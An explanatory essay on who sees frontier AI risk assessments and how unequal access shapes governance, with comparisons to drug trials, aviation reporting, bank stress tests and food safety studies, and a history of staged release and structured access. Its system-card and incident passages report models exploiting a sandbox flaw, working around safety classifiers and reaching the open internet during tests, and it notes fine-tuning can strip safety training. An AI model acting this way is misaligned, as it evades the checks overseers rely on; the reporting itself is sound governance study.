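# Who gets to see AI risk assessments, and what unequal access does to governance

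## What AI risk information is and who holds it

An AI risk assessment is a written judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards against it are adequate. The most important assessments cover frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models of their time. The companies that train these models, known as developers or labs, write most of the assessments. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

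A developer knows things about its model that nobody can find out by using it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, these include the training data, the safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests. Much of this information stays inside the company. This is an example of information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows much more than the other, and lawmakers are often the less informed party.

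### What a risk assessment contains

An assessment normally has four parts: capability tests, safeguard tests, a record of incidents, and the reasoning behind the decision to release. A system card is the public document that a developer issues with a model to summarise tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes all four parts.

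Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic had specialists work with a version of the model without safeguards and score its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could offer). The median score the biologists gave was 2. On an automated virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Such scores are hard to interpret without a threshold, and Anthropic uses two. It treats the model as past the lower threshold, which covers significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the higher one, which covers replacing the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon.

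Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections work. The main protection is a set of classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous exchanges. Testers try to get past them with trick wordings called jailbreaks. Anthropic reported no critical-severity jailbreaks for Fable 5.1.

The incident record covers what went wrong in practice. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated this low severity. Through its own monitoring, Anthropic also found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

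Anthropic released one model in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. It had explained why when it launched the earlier Fable 5, saying that without safeguards, the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage. The September card also repeated that in August Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" in light of recent incidents. Releasing the model anyway is a defensible choice, but outsiders can judge it only if they know what the incidents were.

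While a system card covers one model, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), first issued in February, covers the whole company, including models in internal deployment, which are those the developer uses in its own work, whether or not the public can use them. For each of four kinds of catastrophe, Anthropic describes the route to harm, the relevant models, their abilities, the protections and the remaining risk. It estimates the remaining risk in two ways, as the danger its systems add to what other developers already pose and as the danger if every developer behaved as Anthropic does.

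People can miss what is in such a report even after it is published. Most coverage of the August edition led with the misalignment rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a worse finding from a later chapter, which was that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

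### The access tiers

Readers of this material fall into five groups, or access tiers.

| Access tier | Who belongs to it | Typical document | What the reader usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | System card | Test transcripts, attack methods, internal disagreements |
| Paying subscribers | Firms and professionals who buy specialist analysis | An issue of a paid newsletter | Any means of checking it |
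| Selected governments | Testing institutes and regulators in some countries | A testing institute's report on an unreleased model | The developer's own records and deliberations |
| Vetted outsiders | Evaluators under contract, trusted partners | A risk report without redactions | Whatever the developer did not write down or hand over |
| Developer's own staff | Researchers, engineers, managers | Logs of test runs | Time to read them |

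The tiers cannot be ranked simply by how much each one sees. A contracted evaluator may read passages that no government has seen. A trusted partner, an organisation with early or exclusive use of a restricted model, may know the model well but know little about its risk file. It has structured access, meaning it uses the model through controlled channels without possessing it. Subscribers mostly pay for interpretation, though some of the most detailed interpretation is free. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses published material to review a system card chapter by chapter and dispute one of its main risk judgements.

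The risk information governments receive depends partly on what developers promise to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to share evaluation results and plans for reducing risk with "appropriate government authorities". The paper gives the promise half marks because it was hedged with "may" and "aim to".

### One finding in five documents

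In this invented example, a developer tests an unreleased model on a replica of a mid-sized water company's network, where a barrier separates the office computers from the pump controllers. With its safeguards off, the model reaches the pump controllers in 9 of 40 attempts. With the safeguards planned for the public version, it reaches them in 1 of 40. Engineers fix the weakness that allowed this, the model fails in all of another 40 attempts, and the company releases it.

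The developer's logs hold all 120 attempts, with every command and the model's written reasoning before each step. They show that in two of the nine successes the model used a fault in the replica that no real water company would have, and that in four of the failures it ran out of time while still making progress. These details change the meaning of "9 of 40". The developer also has a message thread in which a tester asks for two more weeks and a manager grants one. Even insiders know this only if they look for it, which can take a lot of work. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had to search that many records to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet.

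Suppose a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, has the model for ten days before release. Its staff build their own replica and succeed in 5 of 20 attempts. Their report goes to ministers, security officials and the developer. It describes the vulnerable equipment and the skill an attacker would still need. It contains nothing about the tester who wanted more time, because nobody told the institute.

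The regulator receives two pages under a confidential reporting duty, a legal duty to supply information that the regulator does not publish. In them, the company reports that the model exceeds its threshold for cyber risk, that it has added safeguards, and that it considers the remaining risk low. This version leaves out the success rates and any mention of water. An official could ask for more, but would first have to guess that something was missing.

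Meanwhile, two employees talk to the writer of a subscription newsletter. Its subscribers learn that the release was delayed a week because of a test involving utilities. In some ways they now know more than the regulator, but they cannot verify any of it.

The public system card has a single sentence stating that the model has the strongest cyber abilities of any the company has released, that it succeeded in some simulated attacks on industrial networks, and that extra safeguards are in place. (Anthropic made much the same opening claim about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but followed it with a chapter of named tests.) The worst-served reader is the security manager of a real water company, who could act on the finding immediately but gets only the public card. A private warning to water companies would help her without telling attackers anything, but none of the five documents is addressed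 to her.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers have four usual reasons for withholding risk information: misuse by attackers, trade secrets, legal or reputational exposure, and national security. Anthropic gave the first two in its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. It said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Its technical staff could still read the removed passages, and it planned to show them to some external reviewers.

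The danger of misuse is a good reason to keep methods out of a public document, since each of the nine successful transcripts from the water test, for example, could serve as instructions for attacking pumps. It is not a good reason to withhold them from a regulator, which has no intention of carrying out an attack. A regulator's copy could still be stolen, but keeping it in a secure reading room and limiting access to a short list of named officials would remove most of that risk.

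Trade secrets also justify withholding information only from the public and competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and testing laboratories under controlled terms. Claims of trade secrecy do need checking, however. METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, read the unredacted Opus 4.6 report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found five redactions, four marked as intellectual property and one as public safety. One of the four contained commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property. METR thought that disclosing the redacted material would have done Anthropic some harm and told the public little, but that some of the information in one redacted passage could have been published with little harm.

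Anthropic does not list fear of lawsuits and bad press among its reasons for withholding information, and that fear does not justify withholding it from either audience. Facts that expose a company to legal claims are often the ones a regulator exists to collect. A reasonable counterargument is that engineers will write fewer candid memos if they expect every one to surface in court. That supports limiting how a regulator may reuse what it receives, but not keeping the memos from the regulator.

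Of the four reasons, only national security can sometimes justify keeping information from a regulator, and then only from particular people. If the flaw in the water network also exists in a military network, officials without clearance and foreign regulators may have no claim to the details. But the decision to withhold them belongs to a government, not to a developer alone.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a similar division for models that developers use in-house, with summaries or redacted versions going to the public and sensitive details going to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels.

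### Governance as an information problem

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argued that governing AI well is partly a problem of information. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) A society needs reliable facts about its aircraft and medicines to keep them safe, and they saw no reason for AI to differ. They described reliable information as nearly necessary for good governance but far from sufficient.

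Users need to know enough about a model to choose between products and to press developers to behave better. Civil society groups need evidence for research and for campaigns on policies and standards. Policymakers need to understand present and likely future risks before they legislate. The paper singles out three subjects that matter to all of these groups: what a model can do, whether it reliably does what its users and developers intend, and how it affects the world.

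Developers could in principle supply all this information themselves, but Anderljung and colleagues gave two reasons not to rely on them. A company may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco firms did for about fifty years. It may also not know about a risk, because a model has too many possible behaviours for any one team to explore and because the company has some incentive not to look. A duty to disclose cannot fix this second problem, which applies even to an honest developer.

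Their remedy was external scrutiny, meaning tests and audits by people whom the developer does not employ. They set six requirements for it under the acronym ASPIRE:

- Access to the models and to background information about them.
- A searching attitude, because fixed tests invite gaming. Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.
- Proportionality, so that riskier models get closer scrutiny.
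- Independence. A developer should give up some control over who the scrutineers are and what they earn, what they examine, what access they get, and what happens to their results.
- Resources, including time.
- Expertise, some of which, as with biological weapons, may exist only in a few government bodies.

Independence matters most of the six, because whoever controls access holds what the authors call "de-facto veto power" over the scrutiny. The recommendation on time is the most outdated. The authors recommended at least six months of outside testing before a release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later, on November 9. Outsiders can work on early versions while training continues, but at that pace a six-month review would still be running when the next model arrived.

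### Seeing, testing and acting

Access to AI risk information can mean reading a document, being able to test its claims, or having the power to act on them. Few people outside a developer have more than one or two of these.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only Anthropic's internal report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

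Testing a risk report's claims requires more than the unredacted text. In the Opus 4.6 review, the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, while Anthropic's answers to METR's questions sometimes had more. Anthropic disclosed privately that an automated scan of its training environments had failed on 4% of them. It also disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on covert side tasks, which measure whether a model can do something suspicious unnoticed. These problems meant the model was probably less capable at this than the published score implied. As a result, METR worried slightly less about the model and slightly more about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers of the public report could not have made either adjustment, even with the redactions removed.

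An evaluator depends on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. In their scheme, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

In principle, legislators have considerable power to act, but they may still lack the facts. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents in the summer of 2026, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent a follow-up letter with questions about the logs. It asked whether the three incidents found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones, and what the models' prompts and reasoning traces showed.

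METR was in nearly the opposite position in November 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic had supplied. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published the review on November 5. Anthropic released its next model four days later, having decided that the model did not cross the company's threshold for that risk. Mowshowitz objected to that decision on November 11, after the release.

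## What older industries show about secret and public risk data

Few researchers have measured the effects of unequal access to AI risk information, partly because the people best placed to do so lack that access. Medicines, aviation, banking and food have much longer records. In each industry, companies or officials once held safety data that others needed, and in some cases researchers later obtained the private and public versions and compared them.

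### Medicines: two records of the same trials

Antidepressants offer the clearest comparison. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results. Doctors read about the same trials in journals, which for decades had no such rules.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to the journal articles about those trials. When other searches found no article, they wrote to the manufacturer. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the measure chosen beforehand, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the 36 trials judged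 negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 appeared as negative or questionable.

| | FDA's record | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
| Trials that looked positive | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |
| Average effect size | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The effect size here is the difference between the average result on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The journal articles inflated it by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Part of the inflation came from trials missing from the journals, and part from trials whose results were rewritten. Nine of the 11 misleading articles omitted the failed main result, and the other two placed it below a more favorable one.

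A doctor who had read every article would therefore have believed that these drugs almost never failed a trial, while the FDA knew that they failed about half the time. Each of the 12 drugs did beat placebo once the researchers pooled all its trials, but the doctor would have overestimated how well they worked, which matters when weighing a modest benefit against side effects. The inflated effect sizes also misled scientists planning new trials. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect size, so a team that planned for an effect size of 0.41 when the true one was 0.31 would have recruited only about 57% of the patients it needed.

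The FDA had what it needed to decide whether to allow the drug on the market. Doctors had to decide what to prescribe, and they were working from a worse record. The FDA's record was not strictly secret. Reviews of the four newer drugs were on its website, and colleagues of the researchers had obtained reviews of the other eight through freedom-of-information requests. Turner had once been an FDA reviewer, which probably helped.

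The study could not establish whether companies held back the failed trials or journals rejected them, and it did not cover side effects. The problem extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, found examples in 40 medical indications.

The main reform was clinical trial registration. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required registration and results reporting for many trials. A register lists trials before their results are known, so outsiders can notice when a trial's results are never published.

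Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the comparison with four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. Effect-size inflation had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and it vanished when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug, vilazodone. The researchers credited the new rules with much of the improvement but said lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought it about anyway. Enforcement of the rules was weak, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines remained uncollected.

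Even when a trial is published, readers may not learn what it found. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 depression trials. Of the 52 with negative or questionable results, 25 were published in journals. Ten of those were reported as positive, and another five had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked.

The European Medicines Agency went further than registration. In October 2016, under a policy adopted in 2014, it began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, which are far more detailed than journal articles. Researchers could then check a trial without relying on the company's own account of it. The agency suspended most of this work in late 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it only in September 2023.

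### Aviation: hiding the name and publishing the hazard

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

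The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and punishes violations, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots and controllers distrusted it and stayed away. So the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how it works today:

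1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what went wrong. A detachable strip on the form carries the sender's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with a copy to the FAA in both cases and the names left in.
3. If the report describes a current hazard, such as a faulty beacon or a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it.
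4. An analyst may telephone the sender to clear up details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy.
5. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The reports they select for full analysis go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The sender also gets limited immunity. The FAA may not use the report against anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the same event from another source, it can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine the sender or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was their first in five years. The sender must also be able to prove, with the returned strip, that they reported the violation to NASA within ten days.

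Confidentiality increases the number of reports because the person who knows most about a mistake is usually the one who made it. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) acknowledged that people had kept quiet about near misses for fear of punishment, and offered them immunity. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that the FAA later withdrew that immunity, that reports then fell so far that it abandoned the scheme, and that they rose about tenfold when NASA took over. Much of this account comes from congressional testimony by aviation groups that wanted to keep the immunity, and NASA's arrival changed several things at once, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of immunity. They are consistent with the later growth in reports to NASA, from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023.

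Collecting many reports makes it possible to see patterns. Eisenbraun describes a pilot near Las Vegas whom a controller had directed to fly at 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. NASA concedes that no one can know how many crashes the reporting system has prevented.

Immunity also hindered enforcement. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it, complaining that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years. The FAA had completed 324 in the same period. He said one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. His critics replied that the abuses were minor and that over a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed its own deadline for checking with NASA. Under the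 compromise that followed, immunity covered only the person who reported, not everyone involved as it had before.

The FAA's near-miss figures show what can happen when an agency controls the data used to judge it. After the government fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA repeatedly cited falling near-miss reports as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, relates that a sceptical consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to get the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions, and found that many had never entered the national database. The FAA then raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and it became clear that near misses had been rising all along. Near misses are a crude measure of safety, since a pilot decides what counts as one, but the FAA had readily cited them when they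 seemed to be falling.

### Banking: the supervisor's secret and the published test

Bank supervision is confidential. US examiners give each bank a rating and a list of problems to fix, and the bank may not disclose either. The usual justification is that depositors who learned of a poor rating might all withdraw their money and ruin a bank that could have recovered. Secrecy is also supposed to make bankers more candid with examiners.

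In the spring of 2009 regulators broke with this practice. Nobody knew which large American banks could survive a deeper recession, so the Federal Reserve and other agencies estimated how much each of the 19 largest would lose in one. On May 7 they published the results for each bank. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever the banks could not raise from investors, but only the car lender GMAC needed that help.

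In a 2010 paper, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Peristiani, Morgan and Savino studied share prices around the announcement of the stress test results. Investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with larger gaps than expected lost value when the figures came out. The paper concluded that the test had helped to calm the panic by producing information that the market lacked. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner examined the later annual tests in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. They found unusually large price movements and heavy trading after the disclosures, and no sign that private analysts had stopped doing their own research.

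Publishing stress test results did not work everywhere. In July 2010, European regulators published a test of 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks. The American test had been strict enough to be credible, and the government had offered capital to banks that fell short.

Confidential supervision can fail even when the supervisor has the facts. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on what they found. Depositors might have put pressure on the bank much earlier if they had known about the findings.

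### Food: opening the safety studies

The dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, began in 2015, when two official bodies disagreed about whether it causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found it unlikely to be carcinogenic. One reason they disagreed was that EFSA also relied on unpublished studies from manufacturers, which the cancer agency did not use. Outsiders who wanted to know which body was right could not read those studies.

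A researcher and four members of the European Parliament separately asked EFSA for studies of glyphosate's effects. EFSA withheld key parts, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, even when it is commercially sensitive. Farmers release glyphosate into the environment on purpose, so the court held that the studies fell under that rule.

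The ruling applied to two requests for documents, but Regulation 2019/1381, which the EU adopted three months later, changed the default for the whole food sector. The European Commission had proposed it the year before the ruling, after more than a million people signed a petition on glyphosate. Since March 2021, EFSA has had to publish the studies behind an application early in its assessment, while outsiders can still comment on them. A company can ask EFSA to withhold listed items, such as details of a manufacturing process, but must show that disclosure could seriously harm its interests.

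The regulation also deals with missing studies, in much the same way as trial registration does. Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA before starting work on any study commissioned to support an application. If a notified study is then left out without a good reason, EFSA can refuse to process the application.

### Four ways to mismanage risk information

In all these cases, somebody had at least produced the information. Ezell and Bucknall take a wider view in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025), using the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to sort harmful practices into four kinds, each of which could occur at an AI developer.

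- **Information generation** means influencing what research happens and how. An AI developer could do this by never running the test most likely to go badly.
- **Information visibility** means controlling who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside. The 22 unpublished antidepressant trials show its effect, whoever was responsible for them.
- **Perceived credibility** means shaping how people interpret evidence and whether they trust it. The tobacco industry ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" to train its employees and allies in cigarette-friendly messages, as *INDRA* (2026), a paper about a tool for searching industry archives, describes.
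- **Information acknowledgment** means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. Tobacco lawyers held seminars on "caution in writing", which presumably left fewer awkward documents for a court to find.

A duty to publish mainly makes risk data visible and does less to make it credible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that tobacco companies distorted public understanding even though evidence was available. Litigation eventually forced the companies to reveal what they knew, but by then the damage to public health was enormous.

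Ezell and Bucknall list seven groups of remedies: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity, risk assessment by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, wider legal privileges, and compulsory experiments. Some of these conflict, since limits on confidentiality make documents public, while a legal privilege can keep them out of court so that staff will write frankly. Aviation achieved both openness and frank reporting by protecting the people who report hazards and publishing the hazards.

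### When secrecy helped, and whether AI is similar

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) presents aviation as a model for AI, and the comparison works well for individual employees. An engineer who disabled a safeguard by mistake has the same reasons to keep quiet as a pilot who strayed off course. Companies are harder to protect. Aviation groups supported the NASA reporting system only after the FAA agreed to remove the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft from the database. There are so few frontier developers that a report without the company or model name would often still identify both. Some reports could still be made anonymous, such as a warning about a flaw in sandbox software that several developers use.

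AI also lacks a body like NASA to receive reports. Pilots confided in NASA because it could not punish them and had the expertise to understand what they said. Regulators who receive confidential reports from AI developers can usually impose fines. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that represents the developers, runs its own information-sharing efforts. Such a forum could have passed on the warning that never reached TWA's pilots, but it would be a poor place to report that its own members were understating a risk.

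Secrecy did the most harm when people who couldn't see the data had to make decisions that depended on it. Doctors prescribing antidepressants were in that position, and so are hospitals and schools choosing an AI model, or water companies defending against one. Transcripts of cyberattacks are more dangerous to publish than antidepressant trials, but bank stress tests suggest that results can be published without the sensitive material. Regulators published each bank's projected losses, but for years the Federal Reserve withheld the full details of its models, partly to stop banks from adjusting their balance sheets to do well on the tests. A developer could likewise publish how often a model succeeded at an attack and how often its safeguards failed, without publishing how the attack was done.

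AI is clearly behind medicine and food on one condition. No general rule requires developers to register a safety test before running it, so outsiders cannot tell how many tests they have not seen. A developer could run an evaluation five times under different settings and report the mildest result, and its system card would look the same as an honest one. Turner and colleagues favored fixing a method in advance because it stops researchers from choosing the most flattering one afterwards, even though the method fixed is not necessarily the best. Registration can be flexible, which matters because developers' testing is exploratory and changes from week to week, and a rigid protocol would make it worse. A developer could file its test plans privately with a regulator or an outside evaluator, change them as often as it liked, and leave a record of the changes.

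Confidential bank supervision relies on examiners who can demand records, inspect the premises and order changes. Few AI regulators have such powers, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that even these can be insufficient. Publication worked best in 2009, when the government announced banks' capital shortfalls together with a way to fill them. A weakness in an AI model may have no ready fix, and attackers can exploit it as soon as they read about it. This is a good reason to delay publication until a fix exists, provided that someone other than the developer decides when the delay ends.

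## Staged release and structured access, 2019 to 2024

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, and the company alone decided when the delay would end. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but it was weak by today's standards. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that the model usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. AI researchers normally published their models in full, and OpenAI's departure from that practice started a long argument about who should be able to study a model that its developer considers dangerous.

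### GPT-2 in four stages

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. The larger versions wrote better, and OpenAI feared that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate spam and abuse.

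*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the delay gave OpenAI time to see the effects of releasing a small model before deciding whether to release a larger one. It also gave other researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become more wary of what it read.

Four universities and institutes worked with OpenAI on the larger GPT-2 models before their public release. Cornell University studied whether readers believed machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect GPT-2's writing. After extensive negotiation, partners signed a non-commercial agreement, used a secure interface, or both.

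OpenAI also monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, but minimal evidence that anyone acted on it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe governments or other highly skilled groups. The result does not show whether the delay worked, because a successful delay and a harmless model would both have led to little visible misuse.

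OpenAI could not control the timing for long. A student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently rebuilt GPT-2. The Munich student chose not to publish the model, but the Brown group released theirs, partly to show that GPT-2 could be rebuilt. By November other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Many academics had disliked staged release from the start. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction among language researchers, some of whom suspected a publicity stunt.

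A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought OpenAI had chosen the wrong way to control GPT-2. Restricting model size was crude because the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, not just at writing fake news. Once people had downloaded a model, OpenAI could neither take it back nor see what they did with it.

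He doubted that any developer could solve this by choosing which pieces of a model to publish. Researchers at Microsoft had tried with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. They published everything except the last piece of code needed to generate text. The chatbot could not reply without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had a working version.

Shevlane proposed that the model stay on the developer's servers and that outsiders use it through an API, which lets their programs send requests and receive answers. The developer would need to control use, for example by vetting users and banning certain purposes, and to stop users from copying or altering the model to escape those rules. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered this way from 2020. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged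 sensitive uses case by case and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

Structured access could also serve safety researchers. A researcher might send the developer a program to analyse the model's internal workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the developer might give trusted researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model.

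### What each level of access reveals

Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) sorts the options for how much such an interface should allow, based on a review of 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Kolt and colleagues, lists the tests that different kinds of access make possible. To compare these kinds of access, suppose an outside researcher wants to know whether a model can write working ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock a victim's files.

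An evaluator with the most basic access can sample outputs by sending prompts and reading the answers. If the model writes ransomware when asked, she knows it can, but if it refuses 500 times, she knows only that it tends to refuse, not whether it is able to comply. Rare behaviour is also hard to find this way, since she would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs once in 10,000. Sampling leaks little, although a competitor could train a cheaper model to imitate the answers.

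Some of this takes less work if the researcher can see the model's output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 0.001. The researcher can therefore calculate how likely the model was to give a particular answer, even one it never gave. But in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that she could also use these probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design.

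Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of her own. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. She could use fine-tuning to remove the refusals and see what the model can do without them. But she would have to choose her examples carefully, or she might teach the model to write ransomware and mistake this for an ability it already had. Her examples and methods would be useful to criminals if they leaked.

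The developer can spare a tester the work of bypassing safeguards by supplying a version of the model without them, one that it never trained to refuse and that runs with the classifiers off. Testing this version is the most direct way to measure what an attacker could get from the model if every protection failed. Access to it reveals almost nothing about the model's design, but a dishonest tester could use it to carry out an attack.

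Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to look for a concept in them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. If no probe can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is probably not making that adjustment for anyone. Testing individual prompts could not give assurance that general, though a probe can also find nothing because it is a poor probe. But detailed access to a model's internals could also help someone reconstruct parts of it.

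With the weights, the researcher can do all of this and also calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the output, which helps her search for failures efficiently. She could also copy the model and run it forever without any rules. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting auditors run whatever procedure they like on the weights without being able to copy them.

Finally, she might see documents about training, including the data, the code and the results of the developer's own tests. These help explain why a model behaves as it does. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from credible sources that the developer had not used that method on the model. Such documents can contain trade secrets, and records of safety tests can reveal a model's weak points.

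In 2023 these differences largely determined who could study what. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, 26 of the 37 company papers used only a model to which the researchers had internal access, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. None of the 19 papers on alignment relied on an API. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said that poor access had ruled out or narrowed their projects.

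### Testing a model without taking it away

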